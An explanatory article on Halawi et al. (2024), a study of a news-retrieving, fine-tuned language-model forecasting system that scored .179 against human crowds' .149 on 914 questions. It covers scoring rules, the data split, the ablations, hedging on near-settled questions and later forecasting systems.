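# Halawi et al. (2024): a language-model forecasting system compared with human crowds

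## The question the paper asked and how it kept score

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* is a paper on whether AI systems can predict public events as well as people do. Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang, Chen Yueh-Han and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, posted it in February 2024, and it appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They built a system around language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text, such as OpenAI's GPT-4), gave it access to news archives and compared its forecasts with those of the crowds on five forecasting websites. On 914 questions, the system came close to the crowds but did not match them overall, scoring .179 against their .149 on a scale where lower is better.

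The paper concerns judgmental forecasting, in which a forecaster takes a question such as whether a rocket will fly by the end of the month, reads the news, considers how often similar things have happened, and puts a probability on the answer. Statistical forecasting instead extrapolates from past numbers, and it works best where data are plentiful and the future resembles the past. People can make judgmental forecasts with very little data, but their time is expensive, their answers can come late, and most of them give little or no explanation. Halawi and colleagues saw a use for language models here, since a model reads quickly and cheaply and can write out its reasoning for others to inspect.

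Earlier forecasting systems had been much less accurate than human crowds. On Autocast, a 2022 collection of questions from three of the same websites, its creators' system picked the right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the human crowd. A later system reached 67.9%.

### Five platforms and their crowds

The five websites are Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. Each question comes with background text, criteria for deciding the answer, and the dates when it opens, when forecasting closes, and when it resolves, meaning that the outcome is settled. While a question is open, the platform continuously combines all its users' forecasts or bets into a single probability, called the crowd aggregate. Each platform calculates this differently.

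Metaculus computes a median of users' latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. A median reduces the effect of outliers. In the site's simplified example, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% produce an aggregate of 60%, while a plain average would give 53%. Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of each user's forecasts. INFER starts from a plain average and then shifts weight towards users with better track records, but Halawi and colleagues could not find the details of this method on its website. Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, where users trade shares in an outcome. The price of a share lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the aggregate, so a price of .25 means a 25% chance.

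Halawi and colleagues describe two of these methods differently from the platforms themselves. They say Metaculus gives more weight to later forecasts in each user's own sequence, while Metaculus says the weights rise from the user with the oldest standing forecast to the user with the newest. They also say that an automated market maker, a formula that adjusts the price after each bet, sets Polymarket's prices. Polymarket's documentation instead describes an order book, with the displayed price normally halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. Neither discrepancy affects the scores, because the researchers copied the platforms' recorded aggregates and did not recompute them.

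This kind of aggregate is harder to beat than a typical individual forecaster. Forecasters have different information and make different mistakes, and those mistakes partly cancel out unless the whole group leans the same way. Metaculus notes in its *Scores FAQ* that a crowd also updates more often than most of its members. For *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* (2023), a Metaculus employee recomputed the site's aggregate using only the 5 to 30 users with the best past records. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, these small groups did worse on average than the full crowd. Some of the crowd's advantage may come from its steady updates, since a small group's forecasts can go out of date.

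The crowd, however, is not a panel of superforecasters, the few people whom researchers select for their exceptional records. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared elite crowds with ordinary ones three times their size and found a large, robust advantage for the elite, both in prediction markets and in polls that ask for probabilities directly. The Metaculus analysis does not contradict this, because its author warned that ranking users by their reputation score on the site is quite different from how organisations select superforecasters. A system that matched the crowd aggregate would probably have beaten most individual forecasters but could still lose to a good team.

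### The Brier score

Halawi and colleagues graded each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast made with complete certainty that turns out wrong scores 1. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores .25 whatever happens.

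The paper's sample question, taken from Metaculus, is whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. The question opened on 17 April, the day SpaceX called off a planned launch because of a frozen valve. Over the next three days the crowd aggregate moved between about .63 and .79, and the question resolved yes on 20 April. A forecast of .70 therefore scores (.70 − 1)² = .09. If Starship had not lifted off before May, the same forecast would have scored .49.

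A forecaster who wants a good Brier score has no reason to shade the number. Suppose the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecaster reports *f*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecast can change it. The other term is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If *p* is .80, the expected score is .16 for the honest forecast of .80, .17 for a forecast of .90, and .20 for a forecast of 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the honest forecast gets the best expected score.

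Under some plausible-looking scoring rules, forecasters can expect a better score if they report a probability they don't believe. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability placed on whatever happened, so that higher is better. A forecaster who is asked whether a fair die will show a six can expect .72 points for the honest answer of 17% and .80 for a dishonest 5%.

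Accuracy, the share of questions on which a forecast lands on the right side of 50%, has a different defect. Forecasts of .51 and .99 earn the same credit, so forecasters have no incentive to distinguish a slight lean from near certainty. About 62% of the test questions resolved no, so a forecaster who answered a flat "no" to all of them would have respectable accuracy but a Brier score of .37, far worse than forecasting 50% on every question. Halawi and colleagues also report accuracy to compare their results with earlier work, but they base their main result on the Brier score.

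### From 50,343 questions to 914

The conference version of the paper gives the raw collection as 50,343 questions and about 6.5 million forecasts, from 2015 to 2024. But its breakdowns by question type and by platform each add up to 48,754, the total that Halawi and colleagues gave in the February version. The filtered set is the same size in both versions.

Much of the raw data was unusable. The sites include questions like "Will I finish my homework tonight?", so the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, flag these before checking the rest by hand. They also removed Manifold and Polymarket questions with few forecasts or little trading, and split multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones. This left 5,516 binary questions, divided into a training set for teaching the model, a validation set for choosing the system's settings, and a test set for the final score.

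| Platform | Test | Validation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 300 | 229 | 70 |
| Manifold | 297 | 170 | 1,258 |
| Metaculus | 275 | 230 | 1,576 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | 161 | 806 |
| INFER | 4 | 50 | 52 |
| All | 914 | 840 | 3,762 |

The researchers separated the training and validation questions from the test questions by date, using 1 June 2023. Every training and validation question had resolved before then, every test question opened afterward, and the researchers discarded questions that straddled the date. They chose it because of the models' knowledge cutoffs. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contain nothing. The models in the forecasting system had cutoffs of April 2023 or earlier, so in principle their training data could not have included the outcome of any test question.

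The study is a backtest, in which the system forecasts questions that have already resolved, using only information from before a simulated date. In a live test, forecasts go on record before anyone knows the outcome. A backtest yields hundreds of graded forecasts without months of waiting, but it is vulnerable to leakage, which occurs when information from after the simulated date reaches the forecaster by any route, so the comparison depends on the stated cutoffs being right.

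The split also changed the mix of questions. Polymarket and Manifold supply 65% of the test questions (597 of 914), compared with 35% of the training questions, because these two sites dominated new questions by mid-2023. The "human crowd" forecast in the headline comparison is therefore usually a market price. In the raw data, Polymarket's and Manifold's aggregates averaged Brier scores of .158 and .155, against .130 for Metaculus and .134 for Good Judgment Open. These averages can't be used to rank the crowds by skill, because they come from different questions, some surely easier than others. But they suggest that the crowd's overall score of .149 depends on this particular mix of questions and crowds.

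The test also measures fairly short-range forecasting. Each test question had to open after 1 June 2023 and resolve before the researchers finished their work the following winter, so none lasted as long as nine months.

### Five simulated dates per question

A forecast made the day a question opens is a different task from one made the day before it closes. Halawi and colleagues therefore had the system forecast each question at up to five retrieval dates. A retrieval date is the simulated date of a forecast, and the system may read only articles published up to then. For *k* = 1 to 5, with the differences counted in days,

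retrieval date *k* = opening date + (closing date − opening date − 1)^(*k*/5).

For a question open for 70 days, about the average, the quantity in brackets is 69. Raising it to the powers 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 1 gives forecasts at about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The dates are concentrated near the beginning because questions tend to be most active just after they open, and because many have closing dates set, out of caution, long after the matter is likely to be decided.

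If a question resolves early, the researchers drop the retrieval dates that fall after the resolution. The Starship question was due to run for 13 days but resolved on day 3. The formula puts its retrieval dates at roughly days 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12, so the researchers keep only the first two. Across the dataset, they keep 86% of retrieval dates.

The five simulated dates are spaced between a question's opening and closing dates, so a question that resolves early can get fewer than five. Spacing them between opening and resolution would give every question all five, but it would leak the answer. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and these can resolve early only if the answer is yes. A question that resolved yes on day 3 would then have all its simulated dates in the first three days, while one that resolved no would have them spread across the whole window.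 The system's prompt includes both the simulated date and the closing date, so the distance between them would become a clue. Closing dates don't reveal the answer, because the platform publishes them in advance.

Metaculus faces a similar problem when it scores its users, so it fixes the weight of each day in advance to keep an early resolution from adding weight to the days before it. Halawi and colleagues' method falls slightly short of that standard because it averages each question's scores over whatever dates remain, then averages across questions. Each of the two Starship dates would thus count for half of the question's score, whereas each would have counted for a fifth if all five dates had remained. In principle, a forecaster could gain a little by leaning towards yes early on. This probably matters little to the comparison, because most dates remain and the system and the crowd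 are scored in the same way.

The researchers departed from the five-date schedule only when they tuned the system on the validation questions. For tuning, they set the simulated date halfway between a question's opening and its resolution, which is the kind of date they had warned against. The test scores use the five-date schedule.

### Where the models started

Before testing their own system, Halawi and colleagues tested 14 existing models without giving them any news. Each model saw only the question, its background, the resolution criteria and the opening and closing dates. The researchers tried two styles of prompt. A "zero-shot" prompt asked for just a number, while a "scratchpad" prompt asked the model to write out reasons for no and for yes before giving a probability. The table shows the better of the two scores for a selection of models, alongside the crowd and some simple rules.

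| Forecaster | Brier score on the test set |
|---|---|
| Crowd aggregate | .149 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview (OpenAI) | .208 |
| Claude-2.1 (Anthropic) | .215 |
| GPT-4-0613 (OpenAI) | .219 |
| Each platform's usual share of yes answers | .22 |
| Llama-2-13B (Meta) | .226 |
| Gemini-Pro (Google) | .230 |
| Always 37%, the overall share of yes answers | .234 |
| Always 50% | .25 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 (OpenAI) | .261 |
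| Llama-2-70B (Meta) | .282 |
| Always "no" | .37 |

Halawi and colleagues concluded that none of the models was naturally good at forecasting, and the simple rules in the table support this conclusion. A forecaster who ignored the question and answered with the usual share of yes outcomes on the platform where it appeared would score .22. Only GPT-4-1106-Preview and Claude-2.1 did clearly better than that. Writing out reasons did not reliably help either. It improved Claude-2.1's score slightly, from .220 to .215, but made Llama-2-13B's much worse, from .226 to .268.

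Someone who put 61% on the correct answer every time would score about .149, and someone who put 54% on it would score about .208. But the crowd had more recent information than the models, an advantage unrelated to judgment. The prompts gave the opening date as today's date, and the models had no information about the preceding months beyond what the background text contained. The crowd's .149 is an average that includes aggregate forecasts from as late as the day before closing, when its members had weeks of news to go on.

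## How the system searches, reasons and combines forecasts

The best unaided model scored .208, and it had no news from after a question opened. Halawi and colleagues built a system that finds relevant news, has language models reason about it in writing, and averages six of their forecasts. For example, one test question from Metaculus asked whether the discussion site Reddit would change or delay its planned fees for outside developers before 1 July 2023. Thousands of Reddit communities were then protesting against the fees. The question opened on 13 June, and the forecast described below has a retrieval date of 14 June.

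### Searching the news

GPT-4-1106-Preview first writes six search queries, using two prompts. With the first prompt, it writes queries directly from the question, and with the second, it breaks the question into sub-questions and bases its queries on those. For an election, the first prompt leads to searches for polls, while the second also leads to searches about campaign finances, economic indicators and geopolitical events. The researchers chose these two prompts from six candidates because their queries found slightly more relevant articles, and kept both because the two sets of queries overlapped very little.

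The system sends the queries and the question itself to NewsCatcher and Google News. Each service returns up to ten English-language articles per query, all published between the question's opening and the retrieval date. For the Reddit question, that period was about a day. The researchers had compared five news services on 24 open questions by adding up GPT-4's relevance ratings for all the articles each service returned. Google News scored 39, NewsCatcher 35 and the weakest service 16.5. Because these scores are totals, a service could score higher by returning more articles as well as more relevant ones.

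The system also reads pages linked in a question's background text. To limit leakage, it reads only those from an approved list of news sites that date their articles, and it discards any page whose date is missing or outside the permitted range.

A search can return more than 50 articles, many of them irrelevant. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each one from 1 to 6 for relevance to the question, and the system drops those rated 3 or lower. The system gives GPT-3.5 only the title and the first 250 words, which saves about 70% of the cost. Halawi and colleagues tested this shortcut on 169 articles, using GPT-4's ratings of the full texts as the standard. GPT-3.5 kept 73% of the articles that GPT-4 rated relevant, and 65% of the articles it kept were relevant by GPT-4's ratings. Halawi and colleagues describe this recall and precision as high, but both figures are modest.

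GPT-3.5 then condenses each remaining article to 100 words or fewer, with instructions to keep any detail that bears on the question. The 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting models, most relevant first. The wording of the summary prompt affected accuracy, with the best of five candidates leading to a Brier score of .193 on the validation set and the runner-up to .201.

### Reasoning in writing

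The researchers wrote 15 reasoning prompts and tested them on the validation set. Each begins with the question, its background, the resolution criteria, the dates and the article summaries. The best one then takes GPT-4-1106-Preview through seven steps:

1. Rephrase and expand the question without losing any information.
2. Give reasons why the answer might be no, and rate the strength of each.
3. Do the same for yes.
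4. Weigh all these considerations together.
5. State an initial probability.
6. Check whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough, and consider anything overlooked, such as the base rate (how often events of this kind happen).
7. Give a final probability.

Several of these steps address faults the researchers had noticed when testing models without the system. The models sometimes misunderstood the question, so the prompt has them restate it. They could also produce weak arguments, and the strength ratings are meant to make these count less than strong ones. The check in step 6 addresses the models' tendency to be overconfident.

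The published answer to the Reddit question comes from the system's fine-tuned model, which follows a similar pattern without instructions to do so. Its reasons for no included the chief executive's firm public stance and an internal memo predicting that the protest would pass. Its reasons for yes included the risk of losing users and developers, which it rated moderate, and Reddit's willingness to negotiate rates with individual organisations, which it rated weak. Its final forecast was .20, and the crowd's was .40. The question resolved no, so the model scored .04 and the crowd .16. This example illustrates the model's reasoning, but it is a single success chosen by hand and so isn't evidence of the reasoning's usual quality.

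### Fine-tuning on selected forecasts

Halawi and colleagues wanted to fine-tune a model to reason well without step-by-step instructions. Fine-tuning normally requires good examples, but there is little high-quality written reasoning by human forecasters. Training directly on outcomes may make a model overconfident, because an outcome is always 0 or 1, even when .70 was the best possible forecast. The researchers instead had language models write the examples and used hindsight to select the good ones.

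For each question they retrieved two different sets of articles and gave each set to two models, GPT-4-1106-Preview and Claude-2.1, with four prompts per model. This made 16 forecasts per question and 73,632 pieces of reasoning in total. Three rules determined which ones the researchers used and what probability each would teach:

- **Beat the crowd.** The forecast must have a better Brier score than the crowd aggregate. This selects forecasts that turned out well.
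- **Stay close to the crowd.** The forecast must lie within .15 of the crowd aggregate. Without this rule, the selection would favour overconfidence. Once an event has happened, any forecast above the crowd's counts as better, including a reckless .99.
- **Average with the crowd.** The probability in the training example is the midpoint between the model's forecast and the crowd's. This further reduces the pull towards whatever happened.

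Suppose the crowd's forecast was .60 and the event happened, giving the crowd a Brier score of .16.

| Model's forecast | Brier score | Distance from crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| .55 | .2025 | .05 | Dropped, because it scores worse than the crowd |
| .70 | .09 | .10 | Kept, with a training target of .65 |
| .85 | .0225 | .25 | Dropped, because it is too far from the crowd |

The forecast of .85 has the best score of the three, but the researchers discard it because it may have been lucky or overconfident.

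Under these rules, a training target is never more than .075 from the crowd's forecast, so the model learns mostly to reproduce the crowd's probabilities, with a small shift towards the truth. The system's prompts don't include the crowd's forecasts on test questions, but some of the fine-tuned model's skill probably comes from crowd forecasts on earlier questions.

The rules left 13,253 examples, or 18% of the total. For budget reasons, the researchers used only the 6,000 most recent to fine-tune GPT-4-0613. OpenAI did not make the newer GPT-4-1106-Preview available for fine-tuning. Each example paired a question and its article summaries with the selected reasoning and the adjusted probability. The examples left out the step-by-step instructions so that the model would learn which kind of reasoning suits which question. For instance, on a question about an Israeli attack on Iran, the fine-tuned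 model drew up a decision tree and then discussed unexpected events that might change the answer.

The researchers say they produced the examples by running the system on the training set at every retrieval date, but the total of 73,632 does not fit that description. It is exactly 16 times 4,602, the number of training and validation questions combined. If they included validation questions, the fine-tuned model's scores on the validation set could be too good. The test scores would not have this problem, because the test questions are all later.

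### Combining six forecasts

The system makes six forecasts for each question and retrieval date. GPT-4-1106-Preview makes three, using the three best reasoning prompts. The fine-tuned model makes the other three by answering the same prompt three times, with some randomness so that its answers can differ.

Halawi and colleagues combine the six forecasts with what they call a trimmed mean. They halve the weight of the forecast furthest from the median, from 1/6 to 1/12, and divide the freed weight equally among the other five, whose weights each rise from 1/6 to 11/60. An ordinary trimmed mean instead discards the highest and lowest values.

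Take the forecasts .20, .25, .30, .30, .35 and .80. The median is .30, so .80 is the outlier. The other five add up to 1.40, and the combined forecast is

(11/60 × 1.40) + (1/12 × .80) ≈ .32.

A plain average would give .37, and an ordinary trimmed mean would give .30.

The choice of formula made almost no difference. In a validation test with six forecasts from the prompted model, the unusual trimmed mean scored .1649, the median .1651 and the plain average .1656. The individual forecasts averaged .1676. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports a similar result with ten forecasts per question. The mean, median and ordinary trimmed mean all scored about .114, compared with .118 for a single forecast.

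Averaging helps for a simple mathematical reason. For *n* forecasts *f*₁ to *f*ₙ with average *m*, and an outcome *o*,

average of (*f*ᵢ − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + average of (*f*ᵢ − *m*)².

The left side is the average Brier score of the individual forecasts, and the first term on the right is the Brier score of their average. The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree, and it equals the amount by which averaging improves the score. In the validation test that amount was only .0020, so the six forecasts typically lay within about .05 of their average. They disagreed little because they came from one model.

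When a language model read all the forecasts and decided on a final one, the result scored .1691 in the validation test, slightly worse than not combining the forecasts at all. Alur and colleagues also found this method less accurate than a plain average, and their reading of the models' reasoning suggested that the models gave too much weight to outliers.

### What each part contributed

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed some of them and scored the remainder on the test set.

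| Version of the system | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview, without news | .206 | 66.6% |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview, with news | .186 | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, with news | .183 | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4-0613, with news | .182 | 70.7% |
| Full system | .179 | 71.5% |

Retrieving news improved the score by .020, about three-quarters of the total improvement from .206 to .179. Fine-tuning and mixing two models account for the remaining .007.

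The reasoning prompt seems to have helped little without news. The system scored .206 with it, and the same model scored .208 with a much simpler prompt. The reasoning prompt may be more useful when there is news to reason about, but the researchers did not test a simple prompt with news on the test set.

The differences among the last three rows are too small to support firm conclusions. The standard errors are .002 to .003, and Halawi and colleagues warn that these probably understate the uncertainty. They conclude from GPT-3.5's strong result that the system does not depend entirely on GPT-4's abilities, which is reasonable because GPT-3.5 had scored .261 at best without help. But the comparison between the two fine-tuned models is uneven, because GPT-3.5 was trained on all 13,253 examples and GPT-4 on only 6,000.

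### How later systems differ

The 2024 system writes all its search queries before it reads any articles, so it can't follow up on what it finds. Many newer systems use agentic search, in which the model reads results and then decides what to look for next. Alur and colleagues compared the two approaches on ForecastBench, a public benchmark with forecasts from both AI systems and people. Their system scored .1230 without search, .1174 with a fixed set of queries similar to the 2024 design, and .1140 with agentic search (lower is better). On the benchmark's prediction-market questions, which are closer to those in the 2024 test, agentic search improved the score much more, from .116 to .085.

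Newer systems also read more than the 2024 system, whose forecasting models worked from 15 short summaries. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) tried a commercial system from FutureSearch on a question about halving the rate of respiratory infections by 2040. It split the research among several agents and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8.

Alur and colleagues also added a supervising model that looks for disagreements among the individual forecasts and runs new searches to resolve them. It replaces the plain average only if it is highly confident in its revision. This improved the score from .1140 to .1125. Language models often give probabilities too close to 50%, so the researchers also pushed the average towards 0 or 1 by multiplying its log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by √3. This turns .70 into about .81 and leaves .50 unchanged.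 Applied to the plain average, this simple formula helped more than the supervising model, improving the score from .1140 to .1076.

Training has changed more fundamentally. Newer projects often use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a resolved question and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. With a reward based on the Brier score, which favours honest probabilities, projects can train the model directly on outcomes, without using the crowd's forecasts to limit overconfidence. However, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaBet* that a common way of rescaling the rewards can make a dishonest probability the best one to report, and they left the rescaling out.

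This approach has made small models competitive. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on prediction-market questions and news headlines, and it matched or surpassed the accuracy of leading models. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 training questions with short answers, such as the name of a country's next prime minister. On a yes-or-no question, a model that reasons badly still has a good chance of giving the right answer and earning a reward. Open-ended questions reduce that problem. The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as much larger commercial ones.

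In both of these projects, as in the 2024 system, the model learned to interpret news that something else had selected. Some researchers now train the model to search as well. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a small model search during reinforcement learning on 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions it scored .254, against .256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools, at about 5% of the cost. Both scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored .25, and much worse than the market, which scored .189, though the researchers present the result as beating the leading models. The questions were hard by design, since the researchers had excluded any on which the market was already below 10% or above 90%.

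The *AlphaBet* project got better results with a model trained to search and forecast at several dates before each event. The model's score on one benchmark improved from .731 to .626. The benchmark uses a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, where lower is better and spreading the probability evenly scores .771. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that search and other research tools improved the scores of all 12 models tested, none of which had AlphaBet's training. The best model scored .546, still worse than the market's .498.

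A strong forecasting system does not yet require specialised training. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments had so far been to combine an off-the-shelf model with information gathering designed for forecasting.

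## Where the system beat the crowd and where it fell short

On the full test set, the system had a Brier score of .179 and the crowd aggregate .149 (lower is better). Halawi and colleagues report a standard error of .003 for each score, so the gap of .030 is far too large to be due to chance. The system's accuracy was 71.5% and the crowd's was 77.0%. The best unaided model scored .208, so the system closed about half of that model's gap to the crowd (.029 of .059).

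### Results by platform and category

The crowd did better on every platform except INFER.

| Platform | Test questions | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | .134 | .104 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | .193 | .157 |
| INFER | 4 | .247 | .310 |
| Polymarket | 300 | .172 | .127 |
| Manifold | 297 | .219 | .200 |

The system beat the crowd on INFER, but the comparison included only four questions. The standard errors are .053 for the system and .086 for the crowd, so one surprising outcome could account for the whole difference.

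Among the larger platforms, the system came closest to the crowd on Manifold and fell furthest behind on Polymarket. Manifold's crowd may be easier to match. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, cites a 2023 comparison in which Metaculus noticeably outperformed Manifold on the same questions.

Halawi and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 sort the questions by subject. The table below adds the scores of GPT-4-1106-Preview without news, when prompted for just a number.

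| Category | GPT-4 without news | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | .177 | .175 | .171 |
| Healthcare and biology | .122 | .074 | .063 |
| Politics and governance | .218 | .172 | .145 |
| Science and technology | .178 | .143 | .114 |
| Education and research | .394 | .163 | .129 |
| Security and defence | .207 | .174 | .129 |
| Economics and business | .244 | .198 | .147 |
| Arts and recreation | .240 | .221 | .146 |

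The system nearly matched the crowd on sports questions, but so did GPT-4 without any news. Neither the system's search nor the crowd's knowledge helped much there, because a forecaster who knows little can score almost as well as a well-informed one when the outcome is close to a coin flip. For example, one question in the dataset asked whether the Charlotte Hornets would beat the Detroit Pistons in an October 2023 basketball game, and the crowd's forecast stayed near 50% for much of the time the question was open.

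On arts and recreation questions, the crowd's forecasts were much more accurate than GPT-4's, and the system closed only about a fifth of that gap, compared with more than half of the gap on politics questions.

Halawi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these categories, because the samples are small and some of the variation could be noise. They also say the system fell far behind on environment and energy, but their results table has no row for that category.

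### Hedging when the evidence is decisive

Almost all of the system's deficit comes from questions on which the crowd was confident. In about half of the forecasts, the crowd's probability was between .3 and .7, and there the system scored .238 and the crowd .240. For the overall scores to come out at .179 and .149, the system must have scored roughly .12 on the other half and the crowd roughly .05. (This is only an estimate, because the paper's averages give equal weight to questions and not to forecasts.)

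The system rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the crowd did. In the February version of the paper, Halawi and colleagues report that on validation questions where the crowd was within .05 of 0 or 1, the system's Brier score was .04 worse than the crowd's. A forecast of 20% adds about that much to the Brier score when the right answer is close to zero.

Halawi et al. (2024) gives an example in which the system was less confident than the crowd. A Polymarket question asked whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost his position as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by 30 November 2023. At the last retrieval date, the system had found articles published on 30 November that clearly stated he had made no official announcement. The crowd's forecast had dropped to 1%. The fine-tuned model listed two strong reasons for no and none for yes, but then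 wrote that it should not be too confident in either direction because McCarthy had expressed uncertainty, and it answered 20%. He did not resign by the deadline, so the model's Brier score was .04 and the crowd's was .0001.

Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model hedges because of its safety training, in which developers teach a model to avoid harmful or unreliable answers. Alur and colleagues, who studied later models, think the cause is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. They found models answering .95 when the outcome was already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. Neither group tested its explanation, for example by comparing the same model before and after such training.

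A commenter suggested that the model's 20% forecast in the McCarthy example came from bad reasoning about dates, not from hedging a more confident estimate. The model had news from 30 November and the question expired that day, but it didn't account for how little time was left. The researchers replied that this was a good point. The Reddit example gives this explanation some support, since the same model also answered 20% there with more than two weeks to go, but two hand-picked examples are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

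If a model's probabilities are consistently too close to 50%, a simple formula can correct them by making them more extreme. But the formula will move forecasts on nearly settled and open questions alike away from 50% if the model can't distinguish between the two.

Calibration gives some evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Suppose 20 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of .16. Another forecaster gives 80 of the events a 5% chance and the other 20 an 80% chance. If those probabilities are right, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of .07.

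Halawi and colleagues found the system well calibrated overall, with some underconfidence near 0 and 1 on the validation set. Standard methods for correcting calibration did not improve its score, which suggests that uniformly pulling forecasts toward 50% was not its main problem.

Stretching the probabilities substantially improved the forecasts of a later system by Alur and colleagues. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that the same kind of correction made a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, slightly worse, raising its Brier score by 1.68%.

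Halawi and colleagues also report root mean square calibration errors of .42 for the system and .38 for the crowd, but the scale of these figures is unclear. If they were in units of probability, forecasts would typically miss the true frequencies by about 40 percentage points, which would be poor calibration. The figures are close to the square roots of the two Brier scores, which are .423 and .386, so they may measure overall error instead, and the paper's calibration plots are better evidence of calibration.

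### The selective setting

Forecasters in real competitions choose which questions to answer and when. Halawi and colleagues therefore also tested the system in a selective setting, where they scored it only on forecasts that met certain conditions. They looked for conditions under which it did well against the crowd on the validation set and settled on three:

- The crowd's forecast is between .3 and .7.
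- The retrieval date is one of the first three.
- The search finds at least five relevant articles.

They then applied these conditions to the test set, separately and together.

| Condition | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | .179 | .149 |
| Crowd between .3 and .7 | 51% | .238 | .240 |
| First three retrieval dates | 66% | .186 | .162 |
| At least five articles | 84% | .175 | .142 |
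| All three | 22% | .240 | .247 |

The 66% comes from the text of the February version. The results tables in both versions give 84%. That is probably a mistake, because questions kept an average of 4.3 of their five retrieval dates, so the first three dates could make up at most about 70% of the forecasts.

When all three conditions were met, the system's Brier score was .007 better than the crowd's, and its accuracy was 58.0% to the crowd's 54.2%. The win is weak for several reasons, though Halawi and colleagues describe it as significant.

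A constant forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of .25, so the crowd's .247 shows almost no skill, and the system's .240 is only slightly better. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave only probabilities between .3 and .7 would expect to score between .21 and .25. In effect, the conditions select the questions on which the crowd's forecasts were least informative.

Selecting questions on which the crowd's forecast is close to .50 also puts the crowd at a disadvantage, because the system can still answer .10 or .90 when it has good evidence. A test that kept only the system's uncertain forecasts would put the system at the same disadvantage.

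The first condition also requires someone to look up the crowd's forecast before deciding whether to use the system. That works if the aim is to improve on an existing crowd forecast. But nobody could check this condition for a question that no crowd had considered, and an automated forecaster would be most useful for those questions.

The lead is also small relative to its uncertainty. The standard errors are .005 for the system and .004 for the crowd. If these errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about .0064, and the lead would be 1.1 times as large. Researchers usually look for a ratio of about 2. Because the system and the crowd answered the same questions, comparing them question by question could give a smaller standard error. But Halawi and colleagues say that their standard errors are probably too low, because the calculation treats forecasts as independent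 when they form a series over time.

The strongest reason to doubt the system's lead on questions where the crowd was uncertain is that it nearly disappeared on the test set. When the crowd's forecast was between .3 and .7, the system's Brier score was better by .047 on the validation set (.199 to .246, where lower is better) but by only .002 on the test set. Some shrinkage is normal, because the researchers had chosen both the system's settings and this range of crowd forecasts for doing well on the validation questions. The models may also have known some of those questions' outcomes from their training data.

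Neither of the other two conditions was enough on its own for the system to beat the crowd. The system's deficit was .030 overall, .024 at the first three retrieval dates, and .033 with at least five articles. On the validation set, however, the system had done better against the crowd when it had more articles.

### Adding the system to the crowd

The system can be less accurate than the crowd and still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Halawi and colleagues tested this by averaging the two forecasts, giving the crowd four times the system's weight, a ratio they chose on the validation set. On the full test set, the average scored .146, slightly better than the crowd's .149, and its accuracy was 77.8%.

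The reason is a weighted version of the formula for averaging forecasts. If the system's forecast *f* has weight *w*, the crowd's forecast is *c* and the outcome is *o*, then the mix *m* = *wf* + (1 − *w*)*c* satisfies

(*m* − *o*)² = *w*(*f* − *o*)² + (1 − *w*)(*c* − *o*)² − *w*(1 − *w*)(*f* − *c*)².

With *w* = .2, the first two terms on the right average .155. The mix scored .146, so the last term, which measures disagreement, lowered the score by .009. This means the system and the crowd typically differed by about .24, which is a large gap. By the same formula, the best weight for the system on the test set is between a fifth and a quarter, close to the .2 chosen on the validation set.

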